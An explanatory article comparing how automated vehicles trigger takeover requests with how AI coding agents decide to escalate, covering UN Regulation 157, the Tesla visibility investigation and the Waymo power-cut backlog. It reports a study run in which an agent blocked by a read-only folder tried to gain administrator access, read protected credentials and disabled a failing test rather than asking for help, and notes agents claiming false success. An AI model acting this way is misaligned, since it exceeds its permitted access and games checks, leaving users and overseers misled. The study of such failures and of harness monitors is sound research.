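# Measured operating limits in vehicles and self-assessed escalation in AI agents

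## How does a measured limit differ from an AI agent's own judgement that it needs help?

Automated vehicles and AI agents both work for long stretches without a person, but sometimes only a person can carry on. A vehicle usually detects this by comparing something it can measure, such as its position or the state of a sensor, with a limit its maker set beforehand. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, browser or database. It mostly has to judge for itself when it needs help.

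A car keeps its own lane on a motorway while the driver reads, and its planned route leaves at the next exit. The lane-keeping system may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of such systems, classes a motorway exit as a "planned event", a situation known in advance in which the car must hand control back. The software compares the car's position with the exit's and alerts the driver.

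A coding agent writing a parser, a piece of software that reads structured text, may find several files into the job that the specification doesn't state what value to return for unreadable input. Code with a guessed value runs as smoothly as code with the right one. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks around gaps of this kind and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated human questions. The tool helps only if the agent first recognises that something is missing and that it can't find the answer by searching. Reading the instructions carefully at the start is rarely enough to recognise this. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description and the question tool.

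The two cases differ in degree. A motorway exit lies outside the car, but the same regulation also lists bad weather and missing lane markings among the events that call for a handover, and there the software that reads the road has to detect that it can no longer read it well. Similarly, Tesla's degradation detection has to recognise poor camera images from the images themselves. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers driver assistance and combines both ideas. It defines a system's boundaries as "verifiable or measurable limits", and then counts a system as active when it "considers itself" to be within them. Agents also sometimes meet limits as clear as a motorway exit, such as a folder that rejects every attempt to write to it.

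### Who has to notice

An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its manufacturer designs it for (road type, speed, weather, place). A takeover request, called a "transition demand" in UN Regulation 157, is the vehicle's signal that a human must resume driving. If nobody responds, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. The regulation provides for the same manoeuvre after a severe failure of the vehicle or the system.

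SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation in numbered levels. Three of them matter here because they make different parties responsible for noticing trouble. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and the system. The introduction to UN Regulation 171 acknowledges that a Level 2 system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, and relies on the driver to compensate. The car warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. These warnings concern the driver's attention, so an attentive driver can get no warning when the system meets conditions it can't handle.

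At Level 3, the system must handle every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain (ODD), and the driver may do other things until the system requests a takeover. The system must therefore detect when it is reaching the limits of its ODD. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) lists common conditions that fall outside the ODD and so trigger a request: poor weather, road works, tunnels, merges and night-time.

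At Level 4, no driver is waiting to take over. These systems typically handle all driving tasks without human intervention, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), so the vehicle has to both detect its own limits and deal with them. International rules for automated driving systems in general are still pending. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on 30 July, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

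A person who gives a coding agent a task and turns to other work is in much the same position as a Level 3 driver, but the agent, unlike the Level 3 system, has no stated domain and no duty to detect its edge. The agent runs inside a harness, the software that executes its tool calls and sets what it may do. Most harnesses offer some way to reach the user. Claude Code has a tool for asking questions, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. An agent escalates when it stops to ask a question, seek approval or hand over the task. Trinh and colleagues observe that agents seldom use these channels at the right moment and fill the gaps with confident assumptions.

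### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger is the condition that causes a takeover request or an escalation. Any trigger has four parts: an observed quantity, a limit for that quantity, a component that compares the two, and a message to the human. A measured limit is a trigger computed from a quantity or rule that is independent of the system's judgement of how well it is doing. A self-assessed trigger depends on the system's estimate of whether it can do, is doing or has done the task correctly. Many real triggers combine measured and self-assessed parts.

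Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describe an AI agent that kept working despite evidence that it needed help. They took repair tasks from real software projects and broke the environment in twelve controlled ways, for example by making the source folder read-only. In one run, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had to fix a bug in a library called sqlparse. By its fifth step, it had seen its edit refused, found that the folder belonged to the administrator account, and failed to change the permissions. Only someone with higher privileges could help. The agent then retried the write, tried to get administrator access, read protected credentials, edited a throwaway copy and disabled the failing test. It stopped when its 80-step budget ran out.

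The observed quantity was reliable here, because the refusals came from the operating system and did not depend on the agent's opinion of its work. The comparison failed, and it was made inside the model. This run was not unusual. Across eight models, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs where it did, typically within the first ten steps, and about a third still used up the whole budget. The budget is also a measured limit, and it stopped every run that reached it, but it counts steps, which give almost no indication of whether the agent needs a person.

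Developers can repair such a trigger in the model's instructions or in the harness. Chen and colleagues first added an escalation tool and an instruction to use it for persistent infrastructure problems that the agent could not resolve. This states the limit in words and leaves the model to check whether it has been reached. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, but hardly changed for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. For that model, they moved the check to a rule-based monitor in the harness, which scanned the tool output for the telltale pattern and prompted a review of the remaining work when it appeared. On held-out tasks, the model's success rate once the environment was working again rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

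The parts then fall out as follows.

| Case | Quantity observed | Limit | Component that compares | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car nears motorway exit | Position (outside) | End of the permitted road (outside) | Fixed rule in the vehicle software (outside the driving judgement) | Takeover request |
| Car loses lane markings | Perception software's reading of the road (inside) | Threshold from the manufacturer (outside) | Fixed rule in the vehicle software (outside the driving judgement) | Takeover request |
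| Agent meets unstated requirement | Model's reading of the task (inside) | Model's sense of what it may safely assume (inside) | Model (inside) | Question in the model's words |
| Agent meets read-only folder, has escalation tool | Refusals in tool output (outside) | Written instruction (outside) | Model (inside) | Ticket in the model's words |
| Same folder, monitor in harness | Refusals in tool output (outside) | Pattern written beforehand (outside) | Rule in the harness (outside) | Prompt to review the remaining work |

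The last row comes close to the first, but the third row shows why even a good monitor does not turn an agent into something like a Level 3 car. Somebody can write a pattern for a read-only folder because operating systems report that fault in a few known ways, but a requirement that nobody wrote down produces no output to match. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests making some of these gaps visible by constructing corner cases for which plausible interpretations of the requirements prescribe different behaviour, and asking a stakeholder about those cases. One can observe that the interpretations disagree, but a person or model still has to think of them first.

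An agent's escalation message can be flawed even when the rest of the escalation is sound. Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge escalation tickets and found that the agent nearly always named the fault and the help it needed. However, 35.7% of the tickets only partly described the agent's progress and the state of its testing, which the next person needs to know to pick up the work.

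### Counting requests against needs

Two facts describe what a trigger does in any situation: whether the situation needed a human and whether the system requested one. Suppose a system meets 1,000 situations, and 100 of them need a human.

| | Human needed | Human not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Request made** | 70 (warranted request) | 90 (false alarm) |
| **No request made** | 30 (miss) | 810 (rightly carries on) |

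Coverage is the share of situations needing a human in which the trigger fires, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The miss rate is the remaining 30%. A false alarm is a request for a human when none was needed. The system raises false alarms in 90 of the 900 situations it could have handled, or 10%. The person who answers therefore receives 160 requests, of which 90 are needless. When real need is rare, even a modest false alarm rate can produce more needless requests than warranted ones, and people learn to approve requests without checking them.

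An agent can also achieve high coverage just by asking many questions. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps. It uncovers four of the gaps, a coverage of 80%, but only 8% of its questions are relevant. Their score is therefore the harmonic mean of coverage (which they call recall) and the share of questions that are relevant (precision), which gives this agent 14.5%.

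A miss does not always lead to a bad result, because an agent can still guess the parser's return value correctly. A benchmark that scores only the finished code gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound decision. If the guess is wrong and the system neither asks for a human nor reports a problem, the result is a silent failure. If the agent also states that it completed the task, that is a false success. The sqlparse run was a less dangerous miss because it hit its step limit, which is visible in the log. The log also shows when an agent submits its patch marked as unverified, an option in the same experiment.

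Filling in the left-hand column of the table is hard because somebody has to know when a human was needed. In a benchmark, the designers determine this when they build the tasks. Trinh and colleagues removed information from tasks and kept only those that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. Chen and colleagues wrote a card for each fault that specifies what evidence suffices and which recovery attempts the agent should make first, so they can also catch requests that come too early, which the table doesn't cover. Nobody writes such cards for a public road. An evaluator could instead count how often the system reports crossing the boundary of its ODD, but a system could report every crossing and still miss every case in which it misjudges an object on a dry, straight motorway well inside its limits.

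### Experiments that begin at the alert

The largest body of research on takeovers cannot provide the miss rate. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which relates drivers' response times to factors such as the urgency of the situation and the presence of a handheld device, and a review of 36 simulator experiments with similar measures. Response time is measured from the alert to the driver's reaction, so cases without an alert drop out of the data.

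In their own study, eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car that appeared to drive itself in traffic jams, while a hidden human drove. An experimenter with a concealed keyboard issued the takeover requests: an urgent one when the experimenter estimated that the gap to the vehicle ahead had grown beyond five seconds, others for tunnels, road works or motorcycles, and some at random. A person and a tablet therefore supplied all four parts of the trigger. This design suits a study of how drivers respond to a request, but it leaves open whether a real system would have detected these conditions.

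The study offers one hint about cases without an alert. The assessors kept watching the traffic even though the instructions allowed them to look away, and a driver who is watching can catch what the system misses. But eight experts thinking aloud on a short ride are weak evidence of how a commuter would behave in the third month of owning the car.

Tests of agents can have the same blind spot. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a set of 100 software tasks with incomplete requirements, has each agent finish its clarification before the main evaluation begins, so the agent has to choose its questions but not decide when to ask. The tasks of Trinh and colleagues have no separate stage for questions, and an agent that finishes a patch without asking any has missed every gap in the task.

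## What makes an automated vehicle ask a human to take over?

Takeover experiments begin at the alert, which an approved lane-keeping system issues for causes on a declared list. United Nations Regulation 157 requires the active system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, and requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation. The regulation specifies some of these and leaves others, such as rain too heavy for the system, for the manufacturer to define. The manufacturer must justify its choices to an independent test body before the car is approved.

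The original United Nations text covered only passenger cars at speeds up to 60 km/h, roughly the pace of dense motorway traffic. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system rated above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### The causes in Regulation 157

For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the system must ask early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. Anyone can calculate that deadline beforehand. An unplanned event is one that the system can't know about when the journey starts but that its designers should expect sooner or later, such as road works, bad weather, an approaching ambulance, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry. The system must ask as soon as it detects such an event, or any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation's requirements.

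An automated vehicle does not ask the human to take over when another car suddenly cuts in. A driver who is reading could not respond in time, so the system has to brake or swerve by itself, and it continues driving if there was no collision.

The driver can also trigger a takeover request by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the seat belt, pressing a pedal firmly or switching on the indicator. The system must also check that the driver is available, by detecting each of at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. A driver can easily pass this check while reading a novel. If the signs are missing, the car gives a distinctive warning for up to 15 seconds and then issues the takeover request. A driver who loses consciousness could therefore go 45 seconds without a takeover request, during which a car at 130 km/h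 covers about 1.6 kilometres.

More generally, the system must normally request a takeover at once if any of the conditions for switching it on stops being met. These conditions are no relevant fault, a successful self-check, a permitted road, a working data recorder, and environmental conditions that "allow the operation". The last condition covers most of the operational design domain (ODD) but gives no figures for it.

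The data recorder stores the reason for each takeover request under one of eight headings, with a timestamp accurate to a second. If a trigger fails to fire when it should, there is no such entry. The recorder also stores collisions and emergency manoeuvres, so investigators can look for any that no request preceded, but a missed request that ended harmlessly may leave no trace.

### A motorway exit, second by second

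Take a car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, towards an exit while its driver reads. The system must give the driver at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, and should then aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If the car holds its speed for those 10 seconds and then brakes at that rate, it needs

distance = speed × 10 s + speed² / (2 × 4 m/s²) = 300 m + 112.5 m ≈ 413 m.

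The latest possible request and an unresponsive driver would produce this sequence:

| Time since request | Distance to exit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 413 m | A light and a sound or vibration call the driver; films and games on the car's displays stop |
| By 4 s | 293 m | The warning escalates and must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 s | 113 m | The minimal risk manoeuvre starts; the hazard lights come on and the car brakes |
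| 17.5 s | 0 m | The car stands still and the system switches off; the hazard lights stay on |

The driver can't simply reactivate the system after such a stop, because that requires a new engine start.

A sensible manufacturer would have the car ask earlier than this. The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which on a motorway may be the hard shoulder, and the car normally has to wait three seconds into the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes. The distance also depends on speed, and at 130 km/h the same calculation gives 524 metres. Every input to the calculation is a number that the car can measure or its designers can look up, so a late request at an exit would usually point to a wrong map, a wrong position or a programming error.

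### A failed sensor, second by second

Suppose instead that the car is travelling at the same speed when its forward radar stops sending data. The regulation treats the failure of a single sensor as an ordinary failure, unless something else impairs safe operation at the same moment. Suppose also that the self-check takes one second to detect the failure (a figure invented for illustration).

The car covers 30 metres in that second. The request then starts immediately, the warning escalates by second 5, and the minimal risk manoeuvre can start at second 11. If nobody responds, the car stops at second 18.5, about 443 metres past the point where the radar failed.

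For the first 11 seconds, the car is still driving itself with one sensor fewer. It may slow down during the request, but it shouldn't stop unless traffic or an obstacle forces it to. The remaining sensors must therefore compensate for the lost radar long enough for a person to put down a book and look up. If a severe failure makes this impossible, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit, the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The manufacturer must declare which failures qualify.

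Software can easily detect that a radar has stopped sending messages, because one should arrive every fraction of a second and the software can count the missing ones. It is harder to detect that a bump in a car park has knocked the radar a degree out of line, because the radar keeps sending messages in the right format. The software needs some other way to detect that those messages are wrong.

### How a car monitors its limits

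Some conditions reach the software as plain measurements, and others only as conclusions that it draws from images and echoes. Typical methods look like this:

| Condition | Usual way to monitor it | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel-speed sensors | Measured |
| Seat belt fastened | Switch in the buckle | Measured |
| Position and type of road | Satellite positioning matched to a map | Measured, but only as good as the map |
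| Brightness | Light sensor | Measured |
| Rain | Infrared sensor behind the windscreen | Drops on the glass measured, effect on vision inferred |
| Component has stopped working | Electrical self-test, missing messages | Measured |
| Component gives wrong readings | Comparison with other sensors | Inferred |
| Detection range | Distance at which the software first picks up objects | Inferred |
| Lane markings, water or ice on the road | Camera images, wheel slip | Inferred |
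| Driver available | Camera pointed at eyes and head | Inferred |

Rain shows how the two kinds mix. A rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much comes back, which is less when drops on the outside let some escape. This directly measures water on a few square centimetres of glass. But the limit that matters is how far ahead the camera can make out a stationary car, which also depends on spray from lorries, the angle of the sun and the colour of the car.

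Regulation 157 addresses that question through the detection range, the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target. The manufacturer must declare a forward range of at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These figures assume braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or little more than half a second, for the software to react. The test body checks the declared range on a track, but bad weather shortens it on the road, and the system has to estimate by how much.

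One example check in the regulation is whether the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since the car started. This is a neat test because it uses ordinary traffic to check detection range and covers everything from the lens to the software. Its obvious weaknesses are that an empty road has nothing to detect, and that detecting a lorry at 150 metres in sunshine is little evidence of how far the system can detect objects in heavy rain an hour later. A system that checks continuously needs a running estimate of its range, and if that estimate is too optimistic, the system won't ask the human to take over.

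When the estimate falls, the system may ask the driver to take over, refuse to start, or slow down until it can stop within its detection range. By the regulation's figures, fog that cuts this range from 150 to 60 metres would mean slowing from 130 to 80 km/h. The driver might notice only that the car had slowed down. This makes the limit of the ODD more gradual and reduces the number of takeover requests that a passing shower would otherwise cause.

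Comparing sensors can reveal faults that no single sensor would show. If the camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres and the radar puts it at 60, and the difference persists, at least one of them is wrong. The software can't determine which from those two readings alone, but it can still ask the driver to take over. With a third sensor, such as a laser scanner, the software can ignore the reading that differs from the other two and keep driving safely during the request. This method relies on sensors failing separately. Heavy snow can degrade the camera and the laser scanner together, and both may then wrongly show an empty road.

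A regulator might try to avoid these inferences by writing the limits as numbers. A commented working draft from the European Commission (2021) does something similar for automated vehicles. It lists a minimum range of vision in fog, a maximum rainfall "according to an official definition", and limits on wind speed, brightness and temperature. Such figures make it much easier to establish afterwards whether a car was outside its domain, but they are less useful to the car itself. Cars have thermometers but rarely rain gauges, so a car would have to estimate millimetres per hour from its windscreen sensor or get the figure from a weather service, whose nearest station may record no rain while it is raining on the car.

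### Where the driver has to notice

No part of this monitoring duty applies in full to Level 2 assistance, where "the responsibility remains with the driver" (UN Regulation 171, EUR-Lex).

The driver of a Level 2 car reads the signs for the motorway exit and takes it without waiting for a request from the car. After the radar failure, the car may well display a warning, but the driver must be ready to act if it doesn't.

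Even at Level 3, the human is sometimes still responsible for noticing some problems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2025) proposed defining the "fallback-ready user" as a person behind the wheel who must be receptive to both requests to intervene and evident vehicle failures. A burst tyre would presumably count as an evident failure, whether or not the car asks for help. A gradual loss of visibility would not be evident to someone watching a film, so they would depend entirely on the car's request.

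### Where the rules apply, and what changes in 2026

The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to Regulation 157. They must accept approvals that other parties grant under the current version, which gives a manufacturer a large potential market for Level 3 cars. This doesn't mean the cars are on sale in those places, and national traffic law still governs what the driver may do while the system is on. China has its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Like Regulation 157, it requires a minimal risk manoeuvre if the Level 3 user fails to take over.

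The UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader set of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The six-month objection period for the draft regulation runs until the end of January 2027. The European Union is expected to adopt the regulation into its approval system soon after the vote and to require approval under it for cars at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

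The system must apparently still detect the end of the ODD, but the way manufacturers prove compliance changes. Session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* describe rules that rely less on strict pass/fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case in the parallel global technical regulation as a structured argument that the manufacturer has found the hazards, reduced them and tested the system sufficiently for its intended use. The manufacturer must also define the ODD.

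According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, the new rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from features that don't. SAE International proposed wording for the official guidance that would require both kinds to aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the ODD (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A vehicle can only do that if it detects that it has left. An argument tailored to each vehicle suits a city taxi better than a table of motorway detection ranges would, but it probably makes vehicles harder to compare, since two manufacturers could defend quite different thresholds for the same rain.

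### Robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

A robotaxi has no driver, so it sends its requests to remote staff. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the "fleet response" agents at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, who answer questions from the driving software. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that robotaxis generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. The trigger is the software's own estimate of its uncertainty, so it is more like an AI agent's question than the request before a motorway exit.

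On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to send its staff a large number of these questions at once. The cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

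Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally asks a human to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog, and the delayed answers sometimes added to congestion.

Waymo doesn't report how many requests the cars made, what share of crossings prompted one, or how long the cars waited. The figure of 7,000 crossings can't substitute for any of these, because it covers only successful crossings and includes an unknown number that needed no help. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate a false alarm rate for that day.

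A backlog can form even with modest numbers, however. Suppose ten human agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute between them. If 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another seven and a half minutes. Requests normally come from unrelated situations across the city and rarely coincide, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help within the same hour. Private cars with Level 3 systems don't have this problem because each car's own driver takes over.

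An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says some of the waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the assistance system handles each car as a separate case. Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". His distinction is partly fair, but the rule for when a car requests help is part of the software, and it had to suit the number of people available to respond.

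Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, which relied on people who could see the state of the whole city. The company has since also changed what triggers a confirmation request. It said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment, and that it was now sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This adds outside information to the software's own measure of uncertainty. The change should reduce needless requests, but it also gives humans fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. How useful those chances were depends on how often a human agent's answer changed what the car was about to do, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

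## When do vehicles fail without asking?

The Waymo cars in San Francisco asked for help, but a vehicle that fails silently keeps driving, and outsiders usually learn of the failure only if it crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether Teslas failed this way when they drove into glare, fog or dust with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on.

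According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), Tesla labels FSD a partial driving automation system, which is SAE International's name for Level 2. At that level, the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD has a defect, and its findings are preliminary.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. As part of the change, it developed a degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras can no longer see the road properly and warn the driver early enough to respond.

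NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian and another of which involved an injury. It first described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it described the problem as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The allegation had moved from how the car drives in fog to whether it detects when it is driving badly. A Level 2 system may well be unable to cope with fog, but the driver needs to know when it can't.

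On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must complete this step before it can proceed to a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the alert came immediately before the impact or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

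The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla judged that the update, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says its concern covers both the original and updated software, and it plans to examine six more recent incidents.

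Three out of nine is a poor estimate of coverage, because all nine are cases in which something went badly wrong, so they are probably harder than the average patch of fog. They also exclude every occasion on which the old software gave a timely warning and the misses that ended harmlessly. The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

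In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA makes 24 numbered requests, with answers due by 12 August. It asks for counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives (misses) for two pieces of detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks how many training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and which conditions the software "cannot recognize". For the conditions the software can recognise, the agency asks how long it takes to recognise an obstruction after the obstruction first appears, and how long it then takes to issue the alert.

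Other requests concern the balance between missed detections and false alarms. A detector typically turns camera images into a score and compares it with a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more dust clouds but also produces more warnings on clear roads, and drivers dislike needless braking. The agency asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the slowing they cause, and whether those changes affected missed detections.

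The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if the detector works perfectly, a driver may miss a silent yellow notice on a screen at the edge of their view. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about relying on cameras alone. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers found.

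CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Tesla generally says FSD requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. This is a serious defence, because drivers can see fog through the windscreen. But they can't see the camera's picture of the road. A driver who has lowered the sun visor may see the car ahead perfectly well and have no reason to suspect that FSD hasn't detected it. The July letter also lists public claims that could weaken a driver's vigilance, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether each one is accurate.

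Tesla also points to its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Even if these figures are correct, the degradation detection could still be poor, because driving into dust or blinding sun makes up a small part of all mileage and even frequent misses there would hardly change the average.

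The investigation remains open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), whose timeline runs to mid-October, lists the March upgrade as the investigation's latest step and shows no resulting recall.

### When one cause disables both the driving and the warning

When a car that relies only on cameras to see the road drives towards a low sun, glare may hide the outline of a slower car ahead. The driving software then detects no vehicle and holds its speed. The degradation detector examines the same image, but if it has been trained to recognise a completely white frame and not this partial loss of contrast, it reports good visibility. The output is then the same as it would be on an empty road, and the driver gets no alert.

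As the gap closes, the car ahead fills more of the image until the software recognizes it or the detector registers a problem. This could explain alerts that arrive immediately before a crash, although the agency has not published a technical account of the nine crashes.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables both a function and the safeguard meant to protect against its loss. The probability of a silent failure is

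P(silent failure) = P(driving software misses the hazard) × P(no warning, given that it misses the hazard).

A detector's overall miss rate can understate how often it fails to warn when the driving software also fails. Suppose cars drive into low sun 10,000 times, always in conditions that call for a warning. The software misses a vehicle ahead on 10 of those occasions, and the detector fails to warn on 1,000, or 10%. If the two kinds of miss were independent, we would expect only one of the 10 dangerous occasions to pass without a warning. But if the detector tends to fail on the same images as the software, it might miss eight of the 10. There would then be eight times as many silent failures, while a test over all 10,000 occasions would still show 90% coverage.

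An AI agent that checks its patch against the same misreading of the task that produced it can go wrong in a similar way.

A radar gives a car a second view with different weaknesses. It sends out its own radio waves, so sunlight doesn't dazzle it, and fog and dust affect those waves much less than they affect visible light. In the low-sun example, the radar would detect an object ahead that the camera doesn't show, and a simple rule could raise an alert when the two disagree. Radars have their own faults, such as echoes from bridges and metal signs, so the rule would sometimes raise false alerts. But the radar's errors would seldom coincide with the camera's, which brings the second factor in the formula back towards the detector's ordinary miss rate or below it.

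A car can have an independent check for sun glare without another sensor pointed at the road. It can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time, its position and its heading. A rule could then treat any stretch with the sun low and nearly straight ahead as suspect, whatever the camera image looks like. This rule would fully qualify as a measured limit, but it would raise false alarms under cloud and would not detect dust.

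The cause of a vehicle's failure can also weaken the human safeguard. Tesla's cabin camera tracks the driver's face and eyes, but Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate when sunglasses hide the eyes. A low sun can therefore blind the front cameras and dazzle the driver, who may then put on sunglasses that stop the cabin camera from monitoring their attention.

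### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers have a standard measure of how well self-tests catch component faults. A dangerous failure leaves a component unable to do its safety task, and diagnostic coverage is the share of such failures that the tests detect. The rest stay hidden:

undetected dangerous failure rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage).

Suppose a radar fails dangerously 10 times per million operating hours (all figures here are invented). In seven of these failures, it stops sending data, which a timer detects. In two, it sends corrupted messages, which a checksum detects. In the last, a knock moves the radar out of line, which neither test detects. The tests catch nine of the 10 failures, a coverage of 90%, leaving one undetected failure per million hours. If the manufacturer adds a test that compares the radar with the camera and catches nine out of 10 misalignments,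 coverage rises to 99% and the undetected rate falls to 0.1 per million hours.

For a fleet of one million cars that each drive an hour a day, this gives:

| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected per million hours | Undetected in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 a day |
| 90% | 1 | 1 a day |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 every 10 days |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% removes nine out of 10 of the remaining silent faults, the same proportion as raising it from zero to 90%. The fleet has 10 dangerous radar failures a day in every row, and coverage determines how many of them lead to a takeover request.

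This calculation works fairly well for components because they fail in a limited number of ways. Engineers can list those ways, estimate the rate of each from laboratory tests and warranty returns, and check the self-tests by cutting a wire or corrupting a message on purpose. But a failure mode that nobody thought of is missing from both the total and the detected share, so it doesn't reduce the calculated coverage.

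This method can miss failures caused by conditions such as glare. A camera facing the sun may have no broken part for a self-test to find, and its listed failure rate is the same at noon as at sunset. A car could therefore have 99% diagnostic coverage for every component and still drive into a dust cloud without a warning.

A separate international standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise while every part works as designed. Developers following it sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then make the known hazardous ones safe and search for the unknown ones. Glare, fog and dust are known hazards, and Tesla had written software for them. The unknown hazards are the specific combinations of light, road surface and vehicle colour that make that software fail.

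Developers can estimate a detector's coverage of a known hazard, such as fog, by testing it on separate scenes in which it should fire. If it fires in all of them, they need about 300 scenes to claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, because a detector that misses 1% of cases would get through 300 without a miss only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The claim applies only to fog like that in the test scenes. Developers can't estimate coverage for smoke from a burning field by adding more fog scenes, and they can't collect scenes of a hazard that nobody has imagined.

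### An autopilot that corrected until it couldn't

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board described such a case in its 1986 report on China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost thrust. The two left engines then produced more thrust than the one still working on the right, which turned the nose right and tended to roll the aircraft the same way.

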